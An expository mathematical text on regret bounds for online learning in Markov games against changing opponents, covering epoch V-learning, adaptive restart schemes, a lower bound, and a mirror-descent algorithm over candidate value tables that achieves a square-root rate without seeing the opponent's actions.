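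The terms $n_j(U_{j-1}-U_j)$ measure how far the values lag behind the targets. If all epochs had the same length, these terms would telescope and leave only the first and last values, but growing epochs leave a remainder. For example, suppose there are no bonuses and the learner has only one action in some state at the last step of the episode. The old value is 0, and the state gives reward 1 on every visit in an epoch of 100 visits, then 0 on every visit in the next epoch of 110. The learner underestimates its reward by 100 in total and then overestimates it by 110. The net overestimate of 10 is $\eta$ times the length of the shorter epoch.

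In general, summation by parts turns the lag terms into a sum of $(n_{j+1}-n_j)U_j$ plus boundary terms. The sum of differences $U_{j-1}-U_j$ does not change if one subtracts the same number from every $U_j$, so the proof subtracts $V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)$. By optimism the last boundary term is then at most zero, which leaves

$$\sum_j n_j\,(U_{j-1}-U_j)\;\lesssim\;\eta\sum_j n_j\big(U_j-V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)\big)+\frac{H\log K}{\eta}.$$

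The loss from the lag is therefore $\eta$ times the gap between the optimistic and the empirical values. This gap need not shrink, as Tian and colleagues had observed for the minimax value, but $C$ limits its total. Apart from the bonus, the gap has two sources: the same kind of gap at the next step, and the learner may earn more at $s$ than the empirical value $V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)$ because the opponent plays worse than it could. No distribution over the learner's actions earns more than $V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)$ against $\nu_h^*(\cdot\mid s)$ when the next state is valued by $V_{h+1}^{\mathrm{emp}}$. The opponent instead plays $\nu_h^k(\cdot\mid s)$, and replacing one distribution by the other changes the expectation of a quantity between 0 and $H$ by at most $H$ times their total variation distance. The excess summed over visits is therefore at most $HC$.

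Each step of the episode multiplies the total gap by up to $1+\eta$, because epoch $j$ uses the value from the previous, shorter epoch. Over the whole episode this factor is at most $(1+\eta)^H$, which is below $e$ when $\eta\le1/H$. Summing the lag over all steps gives the term $\eta H^3C$.

The gap in each visit is also at most $H$, whatever the opponent does, so the lag over all steps is at most $\eta H^2K$. With $\eta=1/(GH)$ this equals $KH/G$, the lag term in V-OL's bound. The new proof therefore improves on V-OL's when the opponent stays close enough to $\nu^*$ for $C$ to give a smaller bound than $KH/G$.

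### From $\sqrt K$ to $K^{2/3}$

If the opponent never changes policy, $C=0$ and the learner should forget as slowly as the theorem allows. With $\eta=1/H$ the bound is $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^5SAK})$. Since empirical and external regret coincide for a fixed opponent, the learner does nearly as well as the best response. Tian and colleagues had asked whether V-learning could achieve a $\sqrt K$ rate against a fixed opponent, and this result was the first proof that it can. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for $H=10$, $S=100$, $A=10$ and a billion episodes, the bound is about 0.3 per episode, compared with 2.0 for V-OL. It is still a factor of $H$ above the lower bound for single-agent problems.

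For $C>0$, the terms $\eta C$ and $\sqrt{K/\eta}$ are equal when

$$\eta=\Big(\frac{K}{C^2}\Big)^{1/3},$$

and both are then $(CK)^{1/3}$. If $C$ is below $\sqrt K$, this $\eta$ exceeds 1, which the theorem does not allow, so the learner uses $1/H$ and keeps the $\sqrt K$ rate. The general bound is therefore of order

$$\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3}.$$

Over $K = 10^6$ episodes, the opponent's deviations can total about 1,000 before the bound exceeds order $\sqrt K$. If this total grows in proportion to $K$, the bound grows as $K^{2/3}$.

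The proof is harder when the opponent reacts to the learner's past actions, because the empirical value depends on all $K$ of the opponent's policies, and the later ones may depend on the random outcomes the proof averages over. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the necessary inequalities for every value function on a fine grid. To limit the regret this adds, they require $\eta\le1/(H\sqrt S)$, which multiplies the $\sqrt K$ term by $S^{1/4}$. The problem does not arise when we measure regret against the minimax value, because that value does not depend on what the opponent plays.

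### One switch can make $C$ large

The best $\eta$ depends on $C$, which the learner cannot compute because it never sees the opponent's policies. $C$ also overstates the difficulty of some opponents. Suppose the opponent in the matching game plays "always 1" for 999,999 episodes and "always 2" in the last one. The minimax mixture of these two policies plays 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each in every state, so it is at distance 1/2 from both. Each of the two steps adds 1/2 to $C$ in every episode, so $C=K$, the same as for an opponent that switches between the two policies every episode.

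Liu and colleagues therefore use a second measure, $L$, which is one more than the number of times the opponent switches policy. In this example, $L=2$. If a learner knew when the switch happened, it could start again at that point.

### Restarting without knowing $C$ or $L$

Their final algorithm runs epoch V-learning repeatedly and starts afresh, with a possibly different $\eta$, when its results are too poor. To judge them, it computes an estimate $\Phi$ from what the learner observes. If the current run has lasted $n$ episodes,

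$$\Phi=\sum_{k\text{ in the run}}\Big(V_1^k(s_1^k)-\sum_{h=1}^H r_h^k\Big)+\sqrt{\iota n}.$$

The learner's first-step value is at least the empirical value, and $\sqrt{\iota n}$ accounts for randomness in the rewards, so with high probability $\Phi$ is at least the regret during the run. The theorem also shows that $\Phi$ is at most a constant times $\eta H^3C+H\sqrt{\iota Sn\log K/\eta}$. The algorithm ends the run when $\Phi$ exceeds a threshold somewhat larger than the second term. This can happen only if the opponent's deviations are too large for the current $\eta$.

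The algorithm works in blocks $b=1,2,\dots$, each of which has two parts.

1. It makes up to $4^b$ test runs with $\eta=1/H$. If the opponent keeps the same policy throughout a test run, $C$ is zero for that run and $\Phi$ stays below the threshold. Every test run that ends therefore contains at least one switch.
2. If all the test runs end, it makes one run with $\eta=4^{-b}/H$, and allows this run the larger threshold for all $K$ episodes. If this run ends too, the assumed $C$ was too small, and the next block uses an $\eta$ four times smaller. (The algorithm never lets $\eta$ fall below $S/K$.)

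The first block has up to 4 test runs and one run with $\eta=1/(4H)$, and the second has up to 16 test runs and one run with $\eta=1/(16H)$.

The test runs and the last run of a block contribute about the same regret. Test runs of lengths $n_1,n_2,\dots$ have total regret of order $\sqrt{n_1}+\sqrt{n_2}+\dots$, which is at most $\sqrt{ZK}$ for $Z$ runs. With $Z=4^b$ this is $2^b\sqrt K$. The last run has regret of order $\sqrt{K/\eta}$, which is also $2^b\sqrt K$, leaving out factors of $H$. The algorithm can stay in a block once $4^{-b}$ has fallen to about $(K/C^2)^{1/3}$, where $2^b\sqrt K$ is about $(CK)^{1/3}$. The regret doubles from each block to the next, so the last block determines the order of the total.

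The same calculation gives a bound in terms of $L$. At most $L-1$ test runs can end, and the algorithm reaches the last run of block $b$ only if $4^b$ test runs have ended. Its cost of $2^b\sqrt K$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{LK}$. Together, these bounds give

$$\mathrm{ENR}_K=\tilde O\Big(\min\big\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\big\}\Big),$$

again up to factors of $H$, $S$ and $A$. The learner must know $K$, but neither $C$ nor $L$.

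If the opponent in the matching game switches once, halfway through, the first test run lasts at least until the switch. If the learner's rewards then fall well below its optimistic values, $\Phi$ crosses the threshold, and a second test run starts and continues to the end. If $\Phi$ stays below the threshold, the learner keeps its old estimates, and its regret is still small because $\Phi$ bounds it.

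The table compares the two parts of the minimum for four opponents in the matching game over a million episodes. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors of $H$, $S$ and $A$.

| Opponent | $L$ | $C$ | $\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3}$ | $\sqrt{LK}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 1, then always 2 from halfway | 2 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 1,414 |
| Plays 1 with probability 0.50 and 0.51 in turn | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 3,154 | 1,000,000 |
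| Always 1 and always 2 in turn | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000 |

The $\sqrt{LK}$ part alone already followed from single-agent theory. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) gives a general method for adapting learning algorithms for fixed environments to changing ones. Its dynamic regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\min\{\sqrt{LT},\,\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}\}$, where $L$ and $\Delta$ are the number and total amount of changes. Dynamic regret is a stricter measure, but this bound becomes linear in $T$ if the environment keeps changing by a constant amount. The $(CK)^{1/3}$ bound avoids this because $C$ measures the distance from one fixed policy, and because the empirical benchmark falls as the opponent's behaviour becomes more varied.

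### The limit for a fixed $\eta$

When $C$ is proportional to $K$ and the opponent switches often, the adaptive bound is still of order $K^{2/3}$. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a better analysis of epoch V-learning with a fixed $\eta$ cannot remove this rate. For every $K$ and every $\eta$ up to 1/2, the algorithm's expected Nash-value regret is at least $K^{2/3}/192$ in some two-step game against some opponent that switches policy at most once.

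As in the earlier game with the room, old observations keep a value estimate too high after the opponent improves. Take a second-step state that the learner visits in each of a million episodes and where it has only one action. The state pays 1 until the last 10,000 episodes and then pays 0. After $j$ episodes without reward, the running average of all its rewards is

$$\frac{990{,}000}{990{,}000+j}.$$

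The average is therefore still 0.99 at the end. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the learner at the first step attributes a total reward of about 9,950 to this state, but the actual total is zero. The difference is almost $K^{2/3}=10{,}000$.

To turn this error into regret, Liu and colleagues give the learner three actions at the first step. Two lead to a safe state where the reward is always 1. The third leads to a risky state where the reward is 1 until the opponent switches and 0 afterward. The minimax value is 1, because the learner can always choose a safe action. Before the switch, all three actions give the same feedback, so the learner has no reason to avoid the risky one. The proof picks as the risky action one that the learner would play at least a third of the time if no switch occurred.

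After the switch, the value of the risky state stays at 1 until the current epoch there ends. Until then, the learner receives the same feedback at the first step as before, so it keeps playing the same way and loses 1 on each visit to the risky state. With $\eta=0.1$ and a third of a million visits, the latest epoch may contain about 30,000 visits, so a switch at its start leads to a loss of about 30,000. Averaged over all possible switch times, the expected regret is at least $\eta K/90$, which exceeds $K^{2/3}/90$ if $\eta>K^{-1/3}$.

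A smaller $\eta$ shortens the epochs, but the learner must then relearn its policy more often. In an epoch of length $W$, it cannot reliably detect a difference of about $1/\sqrt W$ between two actions. If one action is worse by that much, the learner keeps playing it a constant fraction of the time, and each restart of the bandit algorithm erases what it has learned. The total loss is of order $K/\sqrt W$, even if the opponent never changes. The proof uses a game of this kind for $\eta\le K^{-1/3}$, where no epoch is longer than $4K^{2/3}$ visits.

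For a million episodes, the two costs compare as follows, leaving out constants.

| Epoch length $W$ | Cost of the lag, $W$ | Cost of forgetting, $K/\sqrt W$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,162 |

The costs are equal at $W=K^{2/3}$, so the larger one is never below that order.

The constant in the lower bound is so small that at $K=10^6$ it guarantees a regret of only about 52, so the bound is mainly useful for its rate of growth. It also applies only to runs with a single $\eta$ chosen in advance. The restart scheme has regret of order $\sqrt K$ against any opponent that switches at most once, including both opponents in this proof, so the proof does not show that the scheme's $K^{2/3}$ rate against a constantly changing opponent is unavoidable.

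Liu and colleagues attribute the lag to V-learning updating each state's value separately, without ensuring that these values agree with the reward of a whole episode. The algorithm in the same paper controls this disagreement directly and achieves the $\sqrt K$ rate against every opponent.

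## A square-root bound against any opponent with hidden actions

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that a learner can achieve a $\sqrt K$ regret rate without seeing the opponent's actions. Their algorithm has empirical Nash-value regret of $\tilde O(H^{3/2}S_{\text{tot}}\sqrt{AK})$ with high probability. The opponent may change policy in every episode and react to everything the learner has done so far, and the bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has. In February, the same four researchers had written that, to their knowledge, it was not known whether the $K^{2/3}$ rate could be improved.

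They state in their paper that they used OpenAI's GPT-6 to explore algorithmic ideas, develop proof arguments and find links to earlier work. They write that it "materially influenced" the lower bound for epoch V-learning and the design and analysis of the new algorithm. They checked the mathematics themselves and take responsibility for it.

V-learning keeps one value estimate per state, and that estimate lags when the opponent changes. The new algorithm replaces these estimates with a list, made in advance, of every table of values that might be right. It learns a separate policy for each table and shifts weight between the tables as evidence comes in.

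### Many fixed tables

We divide all rewards by $H$, so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. A candidate $v$ is a table that predicts the remaining reward $v_h(s)$ from every state $s$ at steps $2$ to $H$. Predictions are multiples of $1/(HK)$ between 0 and $(H-h+1)/H$, so the number $N$ of candidates is at most $(HK+1)^{S_{\text{tot}}}$. In the matching game, where $H=2$ and $V^*(x)=1/2$, the minimax table has $v(x)=1/4$ and $v(y)=0$.

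Every candidate has $v_1(s)=0$ at the first step and $v_{H+1}=0$ after the last. A separate prediction for the first state would add nothing, since a high predicted total reward is meaningful only if the later predictions support it.

Before episode $k$ the learner has three kinds of numbers.

1. A global weight $w(v)$ on each candidate. The weights add up to 1 and start out equal.
2. An action distribution $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s,v)$ for each state and candidate, which starts uniform. It says how to act at $s$ if the predictions in $v$ are right.
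3. Local mixing weights $q_h(\cdot\mid s)$, a second distribution over candidates at each state. The learner computes them afresh from $w$ and $\pi$ before every episode.

It then plays the mixture

$$\mu_h(a\mid s)=\mathbb E_{v\sim q_h(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\pi_h(a\mid s,v)\big].$$

At the first step $q$ must equal $w$. At later steps the learner may give a candidate $v$ up to $1/\lambda$ times its weight under $w$, so $\lambda q_h(v\mid s)\le w(v)$, where $\lambda$ is a learning rate.

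### What a candidate gains or loses in an episode

Suppose first that at every state it visits, the learner finds out the expected outcome of each of its actions against the opponent's current policy. Liu and colleagues make this assumption to explain the proof and remove it later. For candidate $v$ and action $a$, the outcome is the reward plus the value that $v$ predicts for the next state:

$$X_{h,s,v,a}=\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu_h^k(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\frac{r_h(s,a,b)}{H}+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

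The difference $X_{h,s,v,a}-v_h(s)$ is the Bellman residual. It is positive if the action did better than the table predicted and negative if it did worse. The feedback at each visited state is the residual times a ratio,

$$g_{h,s,v,a}=\frac{q_h(v\mid s)}{w(v)}\,\big(X_{h,s,v,a}-v_h(s)\big),$$

and it is zero at states that play did not reach.

The learner chooses its actions at $s$ with the weights $q$ but keeps its long-run records with the weights $w$. The ratio $q/w$ corrects for this mismatch, because averaging $(q/w)f(v)$ under $w$ gives the same result as averaging $f(v)$ under $q$. The records therefore describe the policy that the learner played.

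The game with the room, where V-OL with $G=1$ failed, shows the effect of the feedback. Staying gives a reward of 0.5. For the first $n$ episodes, the opponent lets the learner in 52% of the time and gives it a reward of 1 in the room. After that, it always lets the learner in and gives it a reward of 0. Suppose there are only two candidates. The hopeful table predicts a reward of 1 in the room, which is $1/2$ after dividing by $H$, and its policy learns to enter. The minimax table predicts 0, and its policy learns to stay. In the room, the learner puts all its local weight on the hopeful table.

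If the hopeful table has global weight $m$, the learner tries to enter with probability $m$. When it gets in, the hopeful table's ratio is $1/m$, so the factors $m$ and $1/m$ cancel on average. The expected gains per episode are as follows.

| Opponent's behaviour | Hopeful table, first step | Hopeful table, in the room | Hopeful table, total | Minimax table, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets in 52%, pays 1 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
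| Always lets in, pays 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each total equals what the table's own plan earns, divided by $H$. The hopeful table receives credit at the first step for the reward it predicts, and loses that credit in the room if the reward does not arrive.

During the first $n$ episodes the hopeful table builds up a lead of $0.01n$. After the change it loses 0.25 per episode relative to the minimax table, so its lead is gone after $0.04n$ episodes and the weight moves to the minimax table. In that time the learner loses $0.5\times0.04n=0.02n$ in reward, which equals its gain before the change, so its regret is close to zero for large $n$. V-OL with $G=1$ took $0.135n$ episodes to stop entering and ended with a regret of $0.048n$. The minimax table was available from the start, and its policy was already to stay.

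### One update for weights and policies

The learner has to update the global weights and the action distributions together, because how well a table does depends on the policy that goes with it. Liu and colleagues therefore combine them in a joint variable

$$z_{h,s,v,a}=w(v)\,\pi_h(a\mid s,v),$$

and update it by online mirror descent. This method moves to the point that best balances a high gain on the latest feedback against staying close to the current point. Here the update is

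$$z^{k+1}=\arg\max_z\big\{\lambda\langle z,g^k\rangle-D(z,z^k)\big\},$$

where $\langle z,g\rangle$ is the sum of $z\,g$ over all entries. The distance $D$ is

$$D(z',z)=S_{\text{tot}}\,\mathrm{KL}(w'\,\|\,w)+\sum_{h,s,v}w'(v)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h'(\cdot\mid s,v)\,\|\,\pi_h(\cdot\mid s,v)\big),$$

and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/p_i')$ is the relative entropy. The maximum has an explicit form. At each visited state, every action distribution changes by exponential weights:

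$$\pi_h(a\mid s,v)\leftarrow\frac{\pi_h(a\mid s,v)\,e^{\lambda g_{h,s,v,a}}}{M_{h,s,v}},\qquad M_{h,s,v}=\sum_{a'}\pi_h(a'\mid s,v)\,e^{\lambda g_{h,s,v,a'}}.$$

The learner then multiplies each global weight $w(v)$ by the product of the factors $M_{h,s,v}^{1/S_{\text{tot}}}$ over the visited states and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A candidate gains weight if its policy did better than its table predicted.

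### Three sources of regret

The proof compares the learner with one fixed point $z^*$, which puts all its weight on the minimax table $v^*$ and plays the minimax policy $\mu^*$. (Suppose for now that $v^*$ lies exactly on the grid.) Let $R^k$ be the learner's expected total reward in episode $k$, divided by $H$. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{NR}_K}{H}=\underbrace{\sum_k\langle z^*-z^k,g^k\rangle}_{\text{learning regret}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\big(\langle z^k,g^k\rangle-R^k\big)}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\Big(\frac{V_1^*(s_1^k)}{H}-\langle z^*,g^k\rangle\Big)}_{\text{optimality gap}}.$$

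The optimality gap is never positive in expectation. At any state after the first step, the minimax policy secures at least $V_h^*(s)$ whatever distribution the opponent uses, so

$$\sum_a\mu_h^*(a\mid s)\,X_{h,s,v^*,a}\ge v_h^*(s).$$

The average residual of the minimax table is therefore at least zero at each of these states, and the ratio $q/w$ that multiplies it is nonnegative. At the first step, $q=w$ and $v_1^*=0$, so the ratio is 1 and the feedback is at least $V_1^*(s_1^k)/H$. The minimax table's total feedback in every episode is thus at least the minimax value divided by $H$. The opponent can make the table's values too low on average but never too high, and this holds however often the opponent changes.

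The learning regret follows from the standard analysis of mirror descent, which gives

$$\sum_k\langle z^*-z^k,g^k\rangle\le\frac{S_{\text{tot}}(\log N+\log A)}{\lambda}+\lambda\sum_k J^k,\qquad J^k=\sum_{h,s,v,a}z^k_{h,s,v,a}\,(g^k_{h,s,v,a})^2.$$

The first term is the distance from the uniform starting point to $z^*$, and the second is a variance term. Since no residual exceeds 1 in size, the expected contribution of a visit to $s$ to the second term is at most $\sum_v q_h(v\mid s)^2/w(v)$. This sum equals 1 if $q=w$, and $1/m$ if $q$ puts all its mass on a group of candidates with total weight $m$, in proportion to their weights.

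### How drift arises

Multiplying by $q/w$ turns the learner's own feedback $\langle z^k,g^k\rangle$ into an average under the policy it really played. The rewards in that average add up to $R^k$, so only predictions remain in the drift. The expected drift in one episode is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(v_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-v_h(s_h)\big)\Big],$$

where at each step $h$ the learner draws the candidate $v$ in the summand from $q_h(\cdot\mid s_h)$ and then the action from that candidate's policy. If the learner drew one candidate at the start and kept it for the whole episode, the sum would telescope to $v_{H+1}-v_1=0$. But the learner draws again at each state, so every state after the first contributes a difference between two averages. One is the prediction for that state among the candidates that led the learner there, and the other is the prediction among the candidates it uses on arrival.

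The difference can be large. In the matching game, suppose a group of candidates with total weight 0.01 predicts the maximum, $1/2$, at $x$ and plays action 1 at $s_1$, while the other candidates predict 0 at $x$ and play action 2. If the opponent always plays 1, the learner reaches $x$ only when it follows the first group. With $q=w$ at $x$, the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.005 on arrival. The drift is then about $0.01\times0.495$ per episode, or about 9,900 units of reward over a million episodes.

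The learner can remove this drift by putting all its local weight at $x$ on the hopeful group. This raises the variance penalty for a visit to $x$ from 1 to 100, but the learner reaches $x$ in only one episode in 100, so the expected penalty is $\lambda$ per episode. With $\lambda=0.001$, it comes to 2,000 units of reward over a million episodes, and a smaller $\lambda$ reduces it.

More generally, the drift would never be positive if the learner followed the candidate with the highest prediction at each state. But that candidate may have a tiny global weight, which makes the variance very large. The learner does better to ignore a group whose weight is below $\lambda$, since the drift that group can cause is also below $\lambda$.

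### Choosing the local weights against every opponent

The learner would like to choose $q$ to minimise drift plus variance cost, but both depend on how the opponent is playing in this episode. For the learner, the opponent's policy amounts to a transition kernel

$$T_h(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b\nu_h^k(b\mid s)\,P_h(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The learner does not know this kernel and cannot estimate it from the past, because a hidden action that the opponent has never used could produce any transition at all. It therefore chooses $q$ to minimise the worst case over every kernel that could exist. The central lemma states that for $\lambda\le1/(2S_{\text{tot}})$ and any weights and policies the learner may have reached,

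$$\min_q\,\max_T\,\big\{\text{drift}+\lambda\cdot\text{variance cost}\big\}\le 2S_{\text{tot}}\lambda.$$

The proof works backwards and computes for each state a level $W_h(s)$ of reward that the learner can support there. This level is the best average prediction the learner can adopt at $s$, minus the costs that follow from adopting it:

$$W_h(s)=\max_p\Big\{\sum_v p(v)v_h(s)-\lambda\sum_v\frac{p(v)^2}{w(v)}-\sum_a\max_{s'}\sum_v p(v)\,\pi_h(a\mid s,v)\big(v_{h+1}(s')-W_{h+1}(s')\big)\Big\},$$

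with $W_{H+1}=0$. Here $p$ ranges over the local weights that the constraint allows. The last term lets the opponent send each action to the state where the predictions exceed the supported level by the most.

Let $\theta_h(v)$ be the largest amount by which candidate $v$ exceeds the supported level at any state of step $h+1$, or 0 if it never does. We claim that the average of $\theta_h$ under the global weights is at most $2\lambda$ times the number of states after step $h$. This holds at $h=H$ because $\theta_H=0$.

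Suppose it holds for $h$, and take a state $s$ at step $h$. Let $G$ be any group of candidates with total weight $m\ge\lambda$. The learner could spread its local weight over $G$ in proportion to $w$, which has a variance cost of $\lambda/m$. Since $W_h(s)$ is the best choice available, it is at least as good as this one:

$$W_h(s)\ge\frac1m\Big(\sum_{v\in G}w(v)\big(v_h(s)-\theta_h(v)\big)-\lambda\Big).$$

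Multiplying by $m$ and rearranging,

$$\sum_{v\in G}w(v)\big(v_h(s)-\theta_h(v)-W_h(s)\big)\le\lambda.$$

Groups with weight below $\lambda$ may violate the constraint on $q$, but the sum for such a group is still below $2\lambda$. This is because each bracket is at most 2, since predictions are at most 1 and the condition on $\lambda$ keeps $W_h(s)$ above $-1$. Let $G$ contain every candidate for which the bracket is positive. The average excess at $s$ beyond what $\theta_h$ already covers is then at most $2\lambda$. Summing over the states of step $h$ proves the claim for $h-1$.

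At the first step $q=w$, so the variance term is $\lambda$, and the remainder is at most the average of $\theta_1$. The total is at most $\lambda+2\lambda(S_{\text{tot}}-1)$, which proves the lemma.

The opponent's policy enters only through $T$, and the lemma holds for every $T$ in each episode separately, so an opponent gains nothing by seeing the learner's policy before choosing its own. Liu and colleagues relate this step to exploration by optimisation, in which the learner chooses its exploration by directly minimising a regret bound.

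### Adding up

The number of candidates satisfies $\log N\le S_{\text{tot}}\log(HK+1)$, so the first term of the learning regret is $S_{\text{tot}}^2/\lambda$ up to logarithms. By the lemma, drift and variance cost add at most $2S_{\text{tot}}\lambda$ per episode. The optimality gap adds nothing. In expectation,

$$\frac{\mathrm{NR}_K}{H}\;\lesssim\;\frac{S_{\text{tot}}^2}{\lambda}+S_{\text{tot}}\lambda K.$$

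Setting $\lambda=\sqrt{S_{\text{tot}}/K}$ makes both terms equal to $S_{\text{tot}}^{3/2}\sqrt K$. Multiplying by $H$ gives a regret of order $HS_{\text{tot}}^{3/2}\sqrt K$ under the simplifying assumption.

Without that assumption, the learner sees the outcome of only the action it played. It estimates the outcomes of all its actions as V-OL does, from the gap between the maximum reward and the reward it received. The small number it adds to the action's probability is now $\lambda q_h(v\mid s)/w(v)$, so it differs between candidates. The noise in these estimates raises the lemma's bound to $2(A+1)S_{\text{tot}}\lambda$.

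A second change works in the learner's favour. An episode visits only $H$ states, so the feedback is zero everywhere else. Liu and colleagues show that the weight on $\mathrm{KL}(w'\,\|\,w)$ in the distance $D$ can therefore be $H$ instead of $S_{\text{tot}}$. This lowers the first term to about $HS_{\text{tot}}/\lambda$, and the sum becomes

$$\frac{HS_{\text{tot}}}{\lambda}+AS_{\text{tot}}\lambda K.$$

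The best $\lambda$ makes this $S_{\text{tot}}\sqrt{HAK}$, and multiplying by $H$ gives the theorem's $H^{3/2}S_{\text{tot}}\sqrt{AK}$.

The theorem is also about empirical Nash-value regret, whose benchmark depends on all $K$ of the opponent's policies, so the table the learner should be compared with can't be known before the last episode. The proof therefore bounds the errors for all $N$ candidates and all deterministic Markov policies at once, which requires a finite grid. It finds the comparison table by solving the empirical recursion backwards and rounding every value down to the grid. Rounding down keeps the table's average residual nonnegative against every policy the opponent played and lowers the benchmark by less than $H$ in total over all episodes.

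### What takes the place of optimism

The learner uses no confidence bonuses and computes no upper estimate of the minimax value. In optimistic value iteration, the proof used the inequality $\bar V\ge V^*$ to replace the unknown benchmark with the learner's own estimate. Here the minimax table is already among the candidates, and the learner doesn't need to know which one it is. The proof needs only that playing this table earns at least the minimax value in every episode.

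Optimism also made the learner try actions it knew little about. Mirror descent partly replaces this effect because it starts from uniform distributions and moves away from them only in response to evidence. Dividing by the action probabilities keeps the estimates for rarely played actions close to correct on average.

The learner is still optimistic in one respect, since at each state it favors the candidates with the highest predictions there. In value iteration, the learner raises an entry more the less often it has seen it. Here, how strongly it favors those candidates depends on how much global weight they still have, and they lose weight when their predictions turn out to be wrong.

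The gap that may not close in V-OL is also not a problem here, because a candidate's predictions never change and so contain no old observations that the proof must account for.

### How good the bound is

The dependence on $K$ and $A$ matches the single-player lower bound, which in terms of $S_{\text{tot}}$ is $H\sqrt{S_{\text{tot}}AK}$. The remaining gap is a factor of $\sqrt{HS_{\text{tot}}}$. With $H=10$ and $S=100$, $S_{\text{tot}}$ can reach 1,000, which makes the factor 100. The bound for optimistic value iteration, which needs to see the opponent's actions, is also 100 times the lower bound when $B=10$, but about 3,200 times when $B=10{,}000$. The new bound does not change with $B$. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a sharper analysis or a stronger lower bound will close the gap.

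Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound, $H^{3/2}S_{\text{tot}}\sqrt{AK}$, is smaller than V-OL's, $H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, only when $K$ exceeds $H^3S^4A$, which is $10^{12}$ episodes for the same sizes and $A=10$.

In a small game the bound becomes useful much earlier. The proof gives explicit constants:

$$\mathrm{ENR}_K\le H-1+2H\sqrt{2(A+1)S_{\text{tot}}K\,C_\delta},$$

$$C_\delta=(H+1)\log N+2S_{\text{tot}}\log A+(H+1)\log(2/\delta).$$

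For the matching game with a million episodes and $\delta=0.01$, $C_\delta$ is about 103 and the bound is about 172,000, while the largest possible Nash-value regret is $K/4 = 250{,}000$. The bound drops below $K/4$ at about 450,000 episodes, close to the nearly 400,000 for optimistic value iteration, although the learner here sees much less.

The choice of benchmark makes a polynomial dependence on $H$ possible. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) show in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that when an adversary changes the transitions in every episode, regret against the best history-dependent policy in hindsight is of order $\sqrt{(SA)^HK}$.

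### An earlier square-root bound with a turn-based benchmark

A $\sqrt K$ regret bound for a learner that cannot see the opponent's actions had appeared once before, in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), but for a different benchmark. The paper studies a learner that can describe its environment only partly. For example, a household robot can predict how objects move but can give only a range of possibilities for what people will do. In the model, each pair of a state and a learner's action has a set of distributions over rewards and next states, and nature may choose any distribution from the set each time.

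For episodic problems, they prove regret of $\tilde O(H\sqrt{S^3AK})$, assuming that nature can play so that the learner's expected remaining reward is at most 1 from every point. Without this assumption, rescaling the rewards gives a bound with another factor of $H$.

Nature picks its distribution after the learner has acted, so the game is turn-based. The benchmark is what the learner can guarantee against an opponent who sees each action before responding. In the matching game such an opponent mismatches every time, so the benchmark is 0 instead of 1/4. Rewards are never negative, so every learner meets this benchmark, including one that always plays 1 against an opponent who always plays 2. Appel and Kosoy allow a stronger opponent but hold the learner to a lower standard. As Liu and colleagues point out, the bound therefore does not carry over to simultaneous moves.

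The two benchmarks differ only where the learner gains by hiding its choice. In the game with the room, staying is safe even if the opponent knows the learner will stay, so the turn-based benchmark is 0.5, the same as the minimax value. Appel and Kosoy's bound therefore gives a $\sqrt K$ guarantee against the minimax value in a game where V-learning's estimates lag.

The guarantee is also stronger against a predictable opponent. It holds for every collection of sets consistent with what nature does, so we can use the most favourable one. Against an opponent in the matching game who always plays 1, the sets can shrink to single distributions, so the benchmark is 1. Against one who alternates between "always 1" and "always 2", the sets must contain both outcomes for each action, so the benchmark is 0, while the empirical value is 1/4.

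Before each episode, the method uses an estimator to predict what would happen under every policy. The learner then picks a distribution over policies that keeps its regret small in every model that is hard to distinguish from the prediction. Regret per episode is then at most of order $\sqrt{HSA}$ times the typical prediction error.

The estimator works like a betting market. Each possible model is a bettor who wins money when the market's prediction contradicts that model, and one extra, pessimistic bettor wins when the market predicts too much reward. The market sets its prediction so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can win forever, so the prediction can be neither wrong about a true model for long nor too hopeful for long. The squared errors add up to about $HS^2$ over all episodes, which makes the typical error $\sqrt{HS^2/K}$. The total regret is then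 of order

$$K\sqrt{HSA}\,\sqrt{\frac{HS^2}{K}}=H\sqrt{S^3AK}.$$

This method does not use confidence bonuses either. The pessimistic bettor penalizes predictions of rewards that are not received, as the Bellman residuals do in the algorithm of Liu and colleagues.

### The cost of computing the policy

The new algorithm has to store a weight and a set of action distributions for every candidate table. In the matching game, whose solution is to toss a coin, each of the two states after the first step has $K+1$ possible predictions, so there are $(K+1)^2$ tables. For a million episodes, that is about $10^{12}$ tables. With two actions at each of three states, the action distributions alone take about six trillion numbers.

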